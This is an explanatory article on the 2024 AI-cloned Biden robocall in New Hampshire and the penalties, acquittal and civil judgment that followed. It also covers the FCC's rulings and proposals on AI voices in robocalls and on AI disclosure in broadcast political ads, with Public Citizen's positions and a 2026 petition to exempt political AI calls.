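# Public Citizen and the FCC on AI voice robocalls and political ad disclosure

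## The fake Biden call, the law it met, and Public Citizen

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the US agency that regulates telephone, radio, television, cable and satellite services. In 2024 it took two steps on artificial intelligence (AI) that bear on elections. In February it ruled that the existing federal law on robocalls, meaning calls that use an automatic dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice, covers AI-generated voices. Later that year it proposed that broadcasters disclose AI-generated content in political ads. Public Citizen, a consumer group, welcomed the ruling but said it would not solve the election problem, then backed the ad proposal and asked for changes. Much of this activity followed a phone call that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice.

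### The call

New Hampshire held its presidential primary on Tuesday, January 23, 2024. The Democratic National Committee had moved the state out of its traditional early place in the calendar at Biden's request, but the state voted early anyway. Biden stayed off the ballot and did not campaign there, but he won the Democratic primary on write-in votes (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

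On the Sunday evening before the vote, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call with an AI-generated deepfake of Biden's voice. The fake Biden complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favorite expression of Biden's. He asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help elect Donald Trump again. In fact, voting in the primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November.

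The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of how the call came about, based on emails, payment records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the man responsible. Kramer, a political consultant with decades of campaign experience, wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on Saturday morning. By 10:13 he had two finished versions of the recording, which the acquaintance had made with voice software from ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. The FCC did not name the acquaintance, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) identified him as Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana. According to Kramer, Carpenter did not know what the recording was for.

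Kramer also needed a number for the caller ID. He wanted a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he deliberately chose the number from public campaign finance filings. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) in a later lawsuit shows. Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, was helping to lead a committee that urged voters to write in Biden's name, the opposite of what the call asked. Strangers began phoning her during dinner that evening, and the next morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office.

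Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a firm that sells recorded-message campaigns, to send the calls. It used the equipment of an affiliate, Life Corporation, which sent some of the calls through Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the public telephone network. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing line in a different voice, inviting anyone who wanted no more such calls to call Sullivan's number.

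Kramer had asked for roughly 25,000 calls. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, 9,581 had gone out. The FCC took this count of calls from Life's answers to a subpoena. The number of people who listened to the message is unknown. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuit put Lingo's share alone at 13,235 calls, but the FCC did not verify that number.

Carpenter told NBC News about his part on February 23, and Kramer admitted his own within days. Kramer said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI and the lack of rules for it. His conduct in the weeks before fits that explanation poorly. On the Monday after the calls, he sent Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh" and, according to Carpenter, said nobody could trace the call. Kramer had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's primary opponents, getting him onto the ballot in two other states. Kramer said the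 Phillips campaign did not know about the call.

### A fine for the false caller ID

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine on Kramer in May 2024 and adopted it on September 26, with one commissioner dissenting. It acted under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids knowingly causing the transmission of misleading or inaccurate caller ID information, known as spoofing, with the intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer had picked Sullivan's number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to display it, so the facts were hardly in doubt. The FCC did not have to show that any voter had stayed home, because under the Act the intent to deceive is enough.

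The cloned voice was therefore not the offense. The FCC wrote that a violation of the Act does not depend on what a call says, so it could have imposed the same fine if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. It treated the imitation of Biden as evidence of Kramer's intent and considered it again when setting the amount. Staff had verified the spoofed number on a sample of 3,000 calls. The FCC charged its customary $1,000 for each of these, then doubled the total, citing, among other reasons, the harm done, the deliberateness of the scheme and the misuse of AI to deceive voters. The legal blog Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the agency accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the robocall law that its February ruling had interpreted.

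Lingo's case also concerned caller ID. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, US carriers must attach a digital signature to the calls they originate so that other carriers can judge how far to trust the displayed number. The highest of its three grades, "A", means that the carrier knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number. Lingo gave that grade to 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls. It had relied on a general certification from Life, earlier checks of the company and 16 years of doing business with it, but had not separately checked whether Life's client had any right to use Sullivan's number. The FCC had proposed a $2 million penalty. Under the settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2024) of August 21, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and tighten its checks on customers.

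When FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel announced the fine on Kramer, she warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay". Kramer did not answer the charges and has refused to pay. The latest report of his refusal is the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*, from November 25, 2025, more than a year after the payment was due.

Collecting the fine may now require a trial. The FCC cannot seize the money and must refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that FCC fines are constitutional, but that a company that refuses to pay is entitled to a jury trial before the department can collect (Coats, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*). Kramer is an individual and was not part of that case, but he could presumably demand a jury too.

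### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under state law for voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanor. The May 2024 indictment had 26 counts, and 22 reached the jury, 11 for each offense. Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison. On June 13, 2025, a jury in Belknap County Superior Court acquitted him on all 22 counts, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

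Kramer never denied arranging the call. His lawyers argued that the statutes did not cover it. They said the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. On impersonation, they pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Ramer wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed", though this can only be inferred because jurors give no reasons with a general verdict. Most of these arguments depended on the unusual status of the 2024 primary. A defendant who deepfaked a declared candidate before an ordinary election would have much less room to argue this way.

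### The robocall law and the civil judgment

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the main US law on robocalls, in 1991. Its central rule bars anyone from calling a home line with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent or an exemption applies. The Act does not define the phrase, but it ordinarily means that no live person is speaking the message. Callers also need advance consent for most robocalls to cellphones (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*).

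Political campaigns are exempt from the consent rule for recorded calls to landlines if they meet certain conditions, including giving the listener a working way to opt out of further calls. The rule applies regardless of whether a message is true, so an honest recorded call to a cellphone can break it, and a dishonest one can comply if the recipient agreed to such calls. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per violation, and a court may triple that amount if the caller acted willfully or knowingly.

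Kramer did eventually face TCPA claims, in a private lawsuit. In March 2024 the League of Women Voters (a nonpartisan group that promotes voting), its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued him and the three companies. They also sued under the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters and under two New Hampshire laws. One requires recorded political messages to name their sponsor, and the other forbids misrepresenting where a campaign call comes from.

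All three voters had received the call on landlines, and Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that it was an exempt political call. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire let the claim go ahead without deciding whether the exemption applied. The judge reasoned that even an exempt call must have a proper opt-out, and that a line that sent people to Kathy Sullivan's personal phone plainly was not one. Lingo settled that month, and the other two companies settled soon afterwards. According to the League of Women Voters, those two companies acknowledged in their settlement that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

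Kramer never appeared in court, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), issued by a magistrate judge on October 17, found him liable on all four claims. Although he had not dialed the numbers himself, he was liable under the TCPA for the companies that acted on his behalf. His acquittal did not prevent this finding, because a civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge. Each voter was due $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the two state laws. The magistrate judge tripled that total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, bringing the award for the three voters to $22,500. District Judge McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved the recommendation on November 20 after nobody objected. The judgment also bars Kramer from running similar robocall schemes anywhere in the country.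 Five days after the order, Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay this money either.

The League's legal director called the ruling a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections. That seems generous, because Kramer defaulted, which meant conceding the facts alleged against him. Nobody contested the case, so the court never settled how the exemption for political calls applies to a message like his. The AI voice was also not decisive under the TCPA, because Kramer's message was a recording, and a recording of the real Biden would still have been a "prerecorded voice."

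### Political ads on licensed stations

The FCC's powers over broadcast advertising come from a different body of law. Radio and television stations need a license from the agency and must serve the public interest in return. When somebody pays a station to air something, the station must announce that it was paid for and by whom. This rule, called sponsorship identification, is why political ads name their backers. Stations must also keep a political file, a public online record of requests to air political ads. It shows who asked for the time, whether the station accepted, what it charged and when the ad ran. Similar duties apply to cable operators and to satellite television and radio. None of these duties covers online ads, including those on social media.

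Under Section 315(a) of the Communications Act, a station that gives or sells time to one legally qualified candidate must offer equal opportunities to that candidate's rivals, and it may not censor what any of them broadcasts. In 1959, the Supreme Court held in *Farmers Educational and Cooperative Union v. WDAY* that a station is not liable for libel in a candidate's broadcast, because it had no power to cut the words. The ban on censorship covers candidates' own ads, but stations may still reject ads from outside groups such as super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Under the ban, a station cannot edit a deepfake of an opponent out of a candidate's ad. It is less clear whether the station may add a label, and Public Citizen asked the FCC for a formal answer to that question.

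### Public Citizen

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, founded Public Citizen in 1971. In its 2024 comments to the FCC, *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, the group describes itself as a national organization that works for consumer rights and democracy, with more than half a million members and supporters. Robert Weissman, its president at the time of the New Hampshire call, was its leading public voice on election deepfakes. The subject fits the group's consumer work because Public Citizen treats a deepfake as a kind of fraud that deceives voters instead of customers. Its examples include images from Ron DeSantis's 2023 presidential campaign that showed Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, and a fake recording from the same year in which a candidate for mayor of Chicago seemed to condone police brutality. Also in 2023, months before Kramer wrote his script, the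 group petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to act against deceptive AI in campaign ads.

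## The 2024 ruling on AI voices and how far it covers election calls

The FCC released its ruling on AI voices on February 8, 2024, eighteen days after the fake Biden call, but it had begun the process before the call. On November 16, 2023, it opened an inquiry into what AI would mean for robocalls and wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the TCPA's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling confirmed that reading. It refers to New Hampshire only by citing a news story in a footnote, though Commissioner Geoffrey Starks discussed the call in a separate statement.

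### What the FCC decided

In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the message. It cited a 2023 federal appeals court decision, *Trim v. Reward Zone USA*, which had described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". That description was a side remark in a case about text messages, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial". If the AI plays recorded speech instead, the call uses a "prerecorded voice" and the same limits apply.

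The ruling changed little for recorded messages like Kramer's. It matters more for AI that holds a conversation, because such a system makes up its sentences during the call instead of playing a recording. A company using one might have argued that it was as good as a live agent, but the FCC rejected that argument in advance, writing that the TCPA allows no "carve out" for technology that claims to be equivalent to one. The FCC relied on its 2020 ruling about soundboards, which let a human agent play recorded clips during a call. It had required consent for those calls even though a person chose every clip.

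Under the ruling, anyone who calls with an AI voice needs prior express consent, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. The message must state at the beginning who is responsible for it. If it advertises or sells something, the consent must be in writing and the caller must offer a way to opt out.

The FCC announced the ruling under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", and people often sum it up that way, but the headline leaves out the main condition, which is consent. In a letter to Senator Ben Ray Luján that April, Rosenworcel wrote that such calls are illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". In the ruling, the FCC accepts that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy, and lets people choose whether to receive them. The ruling is not limited to impersonation, so a synthetic voice that imitates no real person requires the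 same consent as a clone of the president's voice.

No commenter in the inquiry opposed this reading, and several had asked for it. The attorneys general of 26 states did so on January 16, 2024, five days before the New Hampshire call. They had a practical interest because they can sue robocallers under the TCPA. USTelecom, a trade association of telephone companies, and Transaction Network Services, which sells services to phone carriers, also wanted the FCC to state this reading clearly.

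The ruling does not cite Public Citizen as a commenter. The FCC named commenters only as examples, so the group may have filed something too, but there is no evidence that it brought about the ruling, and it did not claim to have done so.

### Public Citizen's objection

Weissman's statement, Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, came out the same day. He thanked the FCC for a "desperately needed rule", said it would protect consumers from AI scams, and urged every other agency to use its own powers on AI in the same way. But he said that, through no fault of the FCC, the ruling would not protect elections, because the TCPA's limit on artificial and prerecorded voices "generally does not apply to non-commercial calls and non-profits". He added that the New Hampshire calls were illegal for other reasons.

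That is roughly right for landlines but wrong for cellphones, which the TCPA covers under a separate ban. The law lets the FCC exempt some calls to home landlines from the consent requirement, and the agency has exempted noncommercial calls since 1992. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) sets out the current conditions for this exemption, including a limit of three calls from the same caller to the same line in any 30 days. The cellphone ban covers any nonemergency call with an artificial or prerecorded voice, whether or not the caller is selling anything, and nonprofits have no general exemption.

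The Supreme Court considered this ban in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). The consultants and other political groups wanted to make political robocalls to cellphones, and argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. In 2015, Congress had exempted calls collecting debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The Court struck down that exemption because it favored debt collection over political speech, but left the rest of the ban in place, so the ban still covered political calls as well as commercial ones.

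The FCC had also recently enforced the TCPA against callers trying to influence an election. In 2020, the conservative hoaxers Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to voters in majority-Black areas. The calls falsely warned that voting by mail could expose people to arrest and debt collection, as Swenson recounted. In 2023, the FCC fined the pair about $5.1 million for calling cellphones without consent. Starks cited that fine in the statement he attached to the AI ruling, so the document Weissman was responding to contained the counterexample.

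The landline exemption is still a gap, and two of the companies in the voters' lawsuit tried to rely on it. Weissman's conclusion is also sounder than the reason he gave for it. The TCPA regulates whether callers have permission, not whether what they say is true, so no reading of "artificial" could have made it a law against election deepfakes.

### The New Hampshire call in four situations

How much the ruling helps a voter depends on the type of phone called, how often the calls come, and what the voter has agreed to, so the same fake Biden message can be lawful or unlawful under the consent rule.

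If an election call with an AI-generated voice reaches a cellphone whose owner never agreed to it, the call violates the TCPA, and its political purpose is not a defense if the owner sues.

A first election call to a home landline needs no consent, because it is noncommercial and within the limit of three calls. The caller must say who is responsible for the message and provide a working opt-out. Kramer's call did neither, but a more careful caller could do both and then play the same false advice about saving one's vote. Having to give a real name at the start would make the call less deceptive, though it might help less if the sponsor had a bland committee name that listeners did not recognize.

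The exemption covers only three calls to that landline within 30 days. A fourth requires consent, even if the caller identifies themselves honestly and offers a proper opt-out. This limit does little against a scheme like Kramer's, which delivered its message on one evening, two days before the vote.

Finally, a voter may have agreed to receive such calls. The TCPA's consent requirement is then met on either kind of phone, even if the message is false. But the consent has to cover the actual caller, so a voter who gave a number to the Biden campaign had not agreed to calls from Steve Kramer.

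Kramer's false caller ID would have been illegal in all four situations, and his use of AI would not have changed how the consent rule applied in any of them. The use of AI would matter if an AI agent had phoned the same voters and talked with them in Biden's voice. Without the 2024 reading of "artificial", it would be much less clear that the TCPA covered those calls.

### A proposal to make callers disclose AI

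In August 2024, the FCC's commissioners voted 5–0 to propose an additional rule requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to say so during the call and to mention AI when asking for consent. Disclosure during the call could help where the consent rule does not, as with the first landline call, because the listener would learn at once that the voice was not a person's.

Consumer Reports backed the plan with a petition signed by more than 50,000 people (*50,000 consumers support FCC AI robocall rulemaking*). AARP, which represents older Americans, argued that AI scams especially endanger seniors and that a disclosure would put them on guard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*.

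The American Association of Political Consultants, which had brought the 2020 Supreme Court case, opposed the rule. AAPC (2024) argued that the costs of complying and of defending against alleged violations might force campaigns to give up AI for calls and texts, and that the rule would amount to a ban for campaigns with little money. The association also thought it unfair to penalize campaigns for using AI on tasks they could do more slowly without it. It gave the example of a campaign that makes customized get-out-the-vote calls in its candidate's cloned voice, with the candidate's permission.

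That example is a fair challenge to a broad rule. A candidate's own approved message in a cloned voice is much less misleading than a forged message from an opponent, yet both would need the same warning. The argument about cost is weaker, at least for voice calls, because callers must already identify themselves at the start of an artificial or prerecorded message, and mentioning AI there would add a few words.

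Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024) reported that by November the consumer groups wanted the FCC to narrow its focus to the calls most likely to confuse people, while industry commenters said no new rules were needed yet. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal since. Until it does, federal robocall rules require a caller to give a name but not to say that the voice is AI.

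### Courts can now disagree with the FCC

In June 2025, the Supreme Court weakened the legal force of FCC rulings like the one on AI voices. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* was a TCPA case about unwanted faxes. The FCC had interpreted the Act to exclude faxes received through online services, and the lower courts had treated that interpretation as binding. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that trial courts in such lawsuits must interpret the TCPA themselves, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect but not treating it as binding.

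A company that a consumer sues over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC got "artificial" wrong, but it would probably lose. The FCC's reading follows the ordinary sense of the word, the appeals court in *Trim* had described an artificial voice similarly, and no commenter objected when the agency asked. The harder cases are likely to mix human and machine, such as a live caller using software that alters their voice as they speak. The ruling's main test, whether a person is speaking, does not clearly settle such cases.

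*McLaughlin* concerned the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. But Congress wrote the agency's power to grant exemptions into the Act, so a court would probably give an exemption more weight than an interpretation. An advocacy group asked the FCC for an exemption in 2026.

### The petition to drop consent for political calls

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, asked the FCC to let political callers reach cellphones with an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment four days later. The waiver would cover noncommercial political callers generally.

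The group offered to accept the conditions that already apply to landlines, which according to The Dispute Index are a limit of three calls in 30 days, an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list for each caller. The TCPA itself also requires that the person called not be charged for calls under this kind of exemption. Cellphones would then be treated like landlines, so the first of the four situations above would become the second, and Weissman's 2024 description of the TCPA would be much closer to true.

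The best argument for the petition is equal treatment. The FCC already lets companies make certain automated calls to cellphones without consent, such as those about package deliveries and bank accounts. Club for Growth's president, David McIntosh, told Swenson that talking with a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a package notice. The group also said AI callers could speak to voters in more languages and make polls more accurate by reaching more people.

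This argument resembles the one that partly succeeded in *Barr*, where the Court objected to a law that favored debt collectors over political speakers. But the Court removed the debt collectors' advantage rather than extending it to everyone. The same reasoning could end the exemption for delivery calls without changing the rules for political calls. The comparison also ignores why people tolerate delivery calls. They have usually ordered the package, whereas a voter may have had no dealings with the group that is calling.

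Shepardson (2026) reported in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* that Club for Growth also denied that these are robocalls, saying that a human starts each call and an AI agent then conducts an interview. Under the 2024 ruling, it does not matter who dialed, because the TCPA limits calls that use an artificial voice separately from calls that use an autodialer. The group would have little need for the exemption if having a human dial put its calls outside these limits.

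Opponents objected to the calls themselves as well as to the risk of deception. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, Rouzer (2026) warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that mimic recognizable voices in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FCC to reject the petition entirely, arguing that an unwanted call to a cellphone is at least as disruptive when it is political, and that there is no workable definition of the calls to be exempted. Commissioner Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" just before the November 3 midterms.

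Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Swenson that an exemption would weaken a major deterrent, but state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. The ban on harmful caller ID spoofing would also remain. But none of Club for Growth's proposed conditions limits whose voice a caller may use, so an AI interviewer with a neutral voice and a clone of a rival candidate would get the same exemption. The petition's case for better polling and more languages supports exempting only the neutral interviewer, and Club for Growth could have asked for an exemption that excluded cloned voices.

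This time Public Citizen took part, joining the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Consumer Federation of America, Common Cause and other groups in an October 5 comment against the petition. Shepardson quoted their prediction that the calls would "enrage a wide swath" of the 98% of the country that has a cellphone. Public Citizen had said in 2024 that the TCPA's voice rule generally did not cover noncommercial calls, but it was now asking the FCC to keep the rule in force for political calls to cellphones, where it plainly applies.

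Swenson reported in early October that the FCC could rule before the end of the month. By October 20 that looked unlikely. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson had told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move toward an order and that asking for comments was routine. That account is secondhand, but the petition does appear to have still been undecided on October 30, four days before the election. The FCC could still grant it for later elections, since having no plans for an order is different from denying the request.

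## Public Citizen's case for disclosing AI in broadcast political ads

The FCC's plan for political ads on radio and television relied on disclosure rather than consent. An ad with AI-generated content could still run, but the station would tell its audience about that content. Rosenworcel announced the plan on May 22, 2024. The commissioners approved it on July 10 in a 3–2 party-line vote, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024), and the agency released it on July 25. The proposed rule would not bind anyone until the agency adopted a final version.

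### How the disclosure would work

Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a station that agreed to air a political ad would tell the buyer about the disclosure requirement and ask in writing whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said no, the station could rely on that answer. The FCC asked for comments on what should happen if the buyer did not reply.

If the buyer said yes, the station would have to air a standard announcement immediately before or during the ad: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A radio station would have to read it clearly and at an understandable speed. A television station could read it aloud or show it as text for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% of the height of the picture. The station would also put a nearly identical notice in its political file, where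 anyone could check which ads had used AI.

The rule would cover candidates' ads and issue ads. Issue ads are paid messages from anyone other than a candidate about a political matter or a controversial public issue. The rule would apply to radio and television stations, and to cable operators, satellite television and satellite radio for the programming they control themselves. It would also apply to companies that send programs from a US studio to a foreign station whose signal reaches American audiences.

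The FCC's definition of AI-generated content covered any picture, sound or video "generated using computational technology" or another machine-based system, if it depicted a person's appearance, speech or behavior, or an event or situation. It specifically included AI voices that sound human and AI actors that look human.

The rule would require an announcement when an ad used AI, but would not ban or restrict that use. The FCC expected some uses to be helpful, such as producing messages in a candidate's voice in several languages, or letting a campaign with little money make more ads. Stations would not have to judge whether an ad was true. Even an accurate ad would need the announcement if it had an AI narrator, and the rule would not require one for a dishonest ad made with real footage and a human narrator.

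The rule would also apply only to media the FCC regulates. Swenson (2024) named the main gap, streaming, in the headline *FCC introduces effectively toothless proposal that would regulate AI everywhere except streaming*, and the rule would not cover social media either. Even on television, the duties would fall on the station, not the advertiser, so a buyer who lied about using AI would not violate the rule.

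### Public Citizen's argument from harm

Weissman responded on the day of the release, in Public Citizen's *New FCC AI Disclosure Rule Is a Desperately Needed Safeguard for Elections*. He said regulators could keep deepfakes from distorting elections simply by requiring disclosure. The FCC's vote had just split along party lines, but Weissman said undisclosed AI benefited no party or ideology, citing twenty state laws on political deepfakes that had all passed with bipartisan support.

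On August 15, Public Citizen and 41 other groups, including the AFL-CIO, the National Organization for Women and the Campaign Legal Center, urged the FCC to adopt the rule promptly. In Public Citizen's *2024 FCC AI Deepfakes Disclosure Sign-On Letter* (2024), the groups asked for no changes. They supported requiring an announcement and a written record, covering both issue ads and candidates' ads, and including cable and satellite services. About a week before the groups wrote, FEC chair Sean Cooksey had said that his agency should study how campaigns use AI before considering new rules, Common Dreams reported.

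Public Citizen (2024) made its full case in a comment on September 19. Its main argument was that a deepfake misleads people differently from an ordinary false claim. If an attack ad says that a candidate took a bribe, viewers know they are hearing an accusation, and the candidate can answer it. If the ad shows the candidate taking the bribe, viewers believe they have seen it happen. Public Citizen compared this to the difference between hearsay and direct evidence. To rebut a deepfake, the victim has to persuade people not to believe their own eyes and ears, and a fake that airs days before an election leaves little time for that.

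Public Citizen also warned of the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI. Candidates could also make deepfakes of themselves to cast doubt on real evidence. Over time, the group argued, voters would lose confidence in what they saw and heard on licensed stations. It was particularly worried about Spanish-language radio and television, where a fake message about how to vote might attract less outside attention than one in English. It saw a similar risk on cable and satellite, where advertisers can target narrower audiences.

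Public Citizen called these harms "easily curable". It argued that the particular danger of AI images and audio comes from people taking them for authentic, so a clear label removes most of it. It expected the burden on stations to be small, because they would only have to ask a question, make an entry in a file and run a scripted announcement.

This reasoning works best for the first harm, because a viewer who knows that AI made the bribe scene can treat it as an accusation again. Labels do much less about the liar's dividend, because they do not stop a politician from disowning a real recording. Fergusson (2024), in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, supported disclosure but warned that a vague announcement could make this problem worse, since audiences would not know which part of an ad to doubt. An advertiser could, for example, place a deepfake next to an obviously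 AI-made cartoon and let viewers assume the label referred to the cartoon. Fergusson wanted the announcement to state what AI had made, such as a depiction of a candidate. Public Citizen did not ask for this, and it cited no research on how audiences respond to labels.

Public Citizen also offered little evidence that deepfakes threatened broadcasting in particular. The DeSantis image and the Chicago recording had circulated on Twitter, Elon Musk had posted a fake video of Vice President Kamala Harris there after it was renamed X, and Kramer had used the telephone. None of the American deepfakes in the comment was clearly a broadcast ad. People were already using the technology in campaigns, but the danger to radio and television was mostly a prediction.

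### A narrower definition

In July, Weissman said that consumers have a right to know "when AI tools are being used" in political ads. By September the group wanted a more selective rule. AI was spreading through ordinary editing software, and if nearly every ad carried a label, viewers would learn nothing from the label. Public Citizen thought the FCC's definition could fairly be read to avoid this problem, but it wanted to remove the doubt.

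Its version covered content "completely or primarily generated or significantly edited" with such technology. It gave examples of ads that show their main subjects doing or saying things they did not do or say, place them in realistic scenes that never occurred, or realistically alter their appearance. One illustration was a person shown in a slogan T-shirt they never wore.

Public Citizen based this on the policies of social media platforms, which had already decided what to label. The closest model was TikTok's policy, which required labels on videos "completely generated or significantly edited by AI" and excluded minor corrections. YouTube asked for disclosure of realistic-seeming content that was meaningfully altered or synthetic, and gave examples similar to Public Citizen's. Meta's experience was a warning against labeling too much. Its "Made with AI" label had confused and annoyed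 users by appearing on content that people had only retouched with AI tools. Meta then kept the prominent label for AI-generated content and moved the notice for edited content into a menu.

X labeled or removed media that someone had "significantly and deceptively" altered. Public Citizen left "deceptively" out of its definition. That was sensible for a broadcast rule, because a station would otherwise have to decide whether a candidate's ad was deceptive before labeling it. A written policy is also not enough. Public Citizen noted that Musk, who owns X, had broken the platform's deepfake policy with the Harris video.

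### Three ads under the two definitions

Suppose a campaign films its candidate at a factory and uses AI to correct the color. It is unclear whether the FCC's definition would cover this ad. The word "generated" suggests that touching up real footage does not count, but "computational technology" describes almost any modern editing equipment, and the announcement refers to content generated "in whole or in part". The State Broadcasters Associations (2024), which opposed the rule, thought the definition would cover nearly all political ads, and gave automatic color adjustment and background noise removal as examples. Under Public Citizen's definition, the ad needs no label because the edit is not significant. It would need one if the edit realistically changed how a person looked, for instance by making a healthy opponent appear seriously ill.

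An ad in which an opponent's cloned voice confesses to something needs a label under both definitions. The FCC's covers human-sounding AI voices, and Public Citizen's covers subjects who appear to say what they did not say. The ad also needs a label if the words are real and only the voice is fake. Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* describes a YouTube ad from early 2026 in which an AI version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, read apparently his own tweets and added approving remarks such as "so true". That ad contained enough AI-generated content to meet either definition if it had run on television. But both definitions would also cover a candidate who used a clone of their own voice to address voters in Spanish, a use the FCC had listed among the benefits of AI.

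The last ad shows a huge crowd at a rally, in a scene made entirely by AI. It needs a label under both definitions, since AI generated the video and the event never took place. The definitions could lead to different results if the campaign had filmed a real rally and used AI to add people. The FCC's definition would probably cover any added people, because AI generated part of the picture. Public Citizen's would cover them only if the edit was significant. Filling an empty hall clearly would be significant, but adding a few faces at the back probably would not.

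Public Citizen's change would therefore exempt routine editing from labeling, but not harmless content that AI generated from scratch. An anonymous AI-generated crowd behind a slogan about taxes misleads viewers no more than stock footage does, yet an ad with that crowd would carry the same announcement as an ad with a forged confession. Fergusson's more specific wording would have distinguished between those two ads.

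### Timing and undisclosed deepfakes

The FCC proposed an announcement before or during the ad, so a television station could have shown the text in the final four seconds. It also asked whether stations should be allowed to make the announcement afterwards. Public Citizen wanted a stricter rule, with the announcement immediately before the ad or at its start. Viewers could then judge the content as they watched, whereas a later announcement is easier to miss and comes after the ad has made its impression.

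The FCC also asked what a station should do if the advertiser had not disclosed any use of AI but a credible third party reported it. Public Citizen answered that if the evidence was compelling, the station should add the label itself, at the start of the ad. If the evidence raised legitimate questions but was not compelling, the station should immediately go back to the advertiser. This would give the victim of a deepfake a quick remedy even when the advertiser had lied.

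Public Citizen's example of compelling evidence was a statement by the person in the ad that they had not said or done what it showed. That standard is risky because a dishonest politician, of the kind the group had warned about earlier, could deny a genuine recording and have the station label it as AI. The group did not explain what a station should do if the advertiser stood by the footage. Requiring support for the denial, such as the original recording or an expert's analysis, would have reduced this risk but slowed the remedy in the last days of a campaign.

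Ads inside network and syndicated programs raised another difficulty because the local station never deals with the buyer. The FCC considered having stations ask their program suppliers about AI once a year or once a season, or exempting these ads. Public Citizen wanted stations to tell networks and syndicators about the rule and ask them about AI at the start of each season or year, then more often before every primary and general election. It suggested asking once a month during the last 120 days. Even monthly questions could miss an ad that a campaign made in the final week, unless the supplier volunteered the information, so Public Citizen thought it particularly important that stations have a reliable way to add a label to these programs after a credible report.

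### Section 315(a) and the state laws

Public Citizen also asked the FCC to find formally, whether or not it adopted the rule, that neutral disclaimers about AI are not censorship under Section 315(a), which forbids stations to censor candidates' ads. The group wrote that broadcasters believed the section prevented them from requiring a disclosure even when they were certain that AI had made an ad. The Broadcast Law Blog, which is written by lawyers, was less definite, calling it "a real question" whether a station could impose a label on a candidate.

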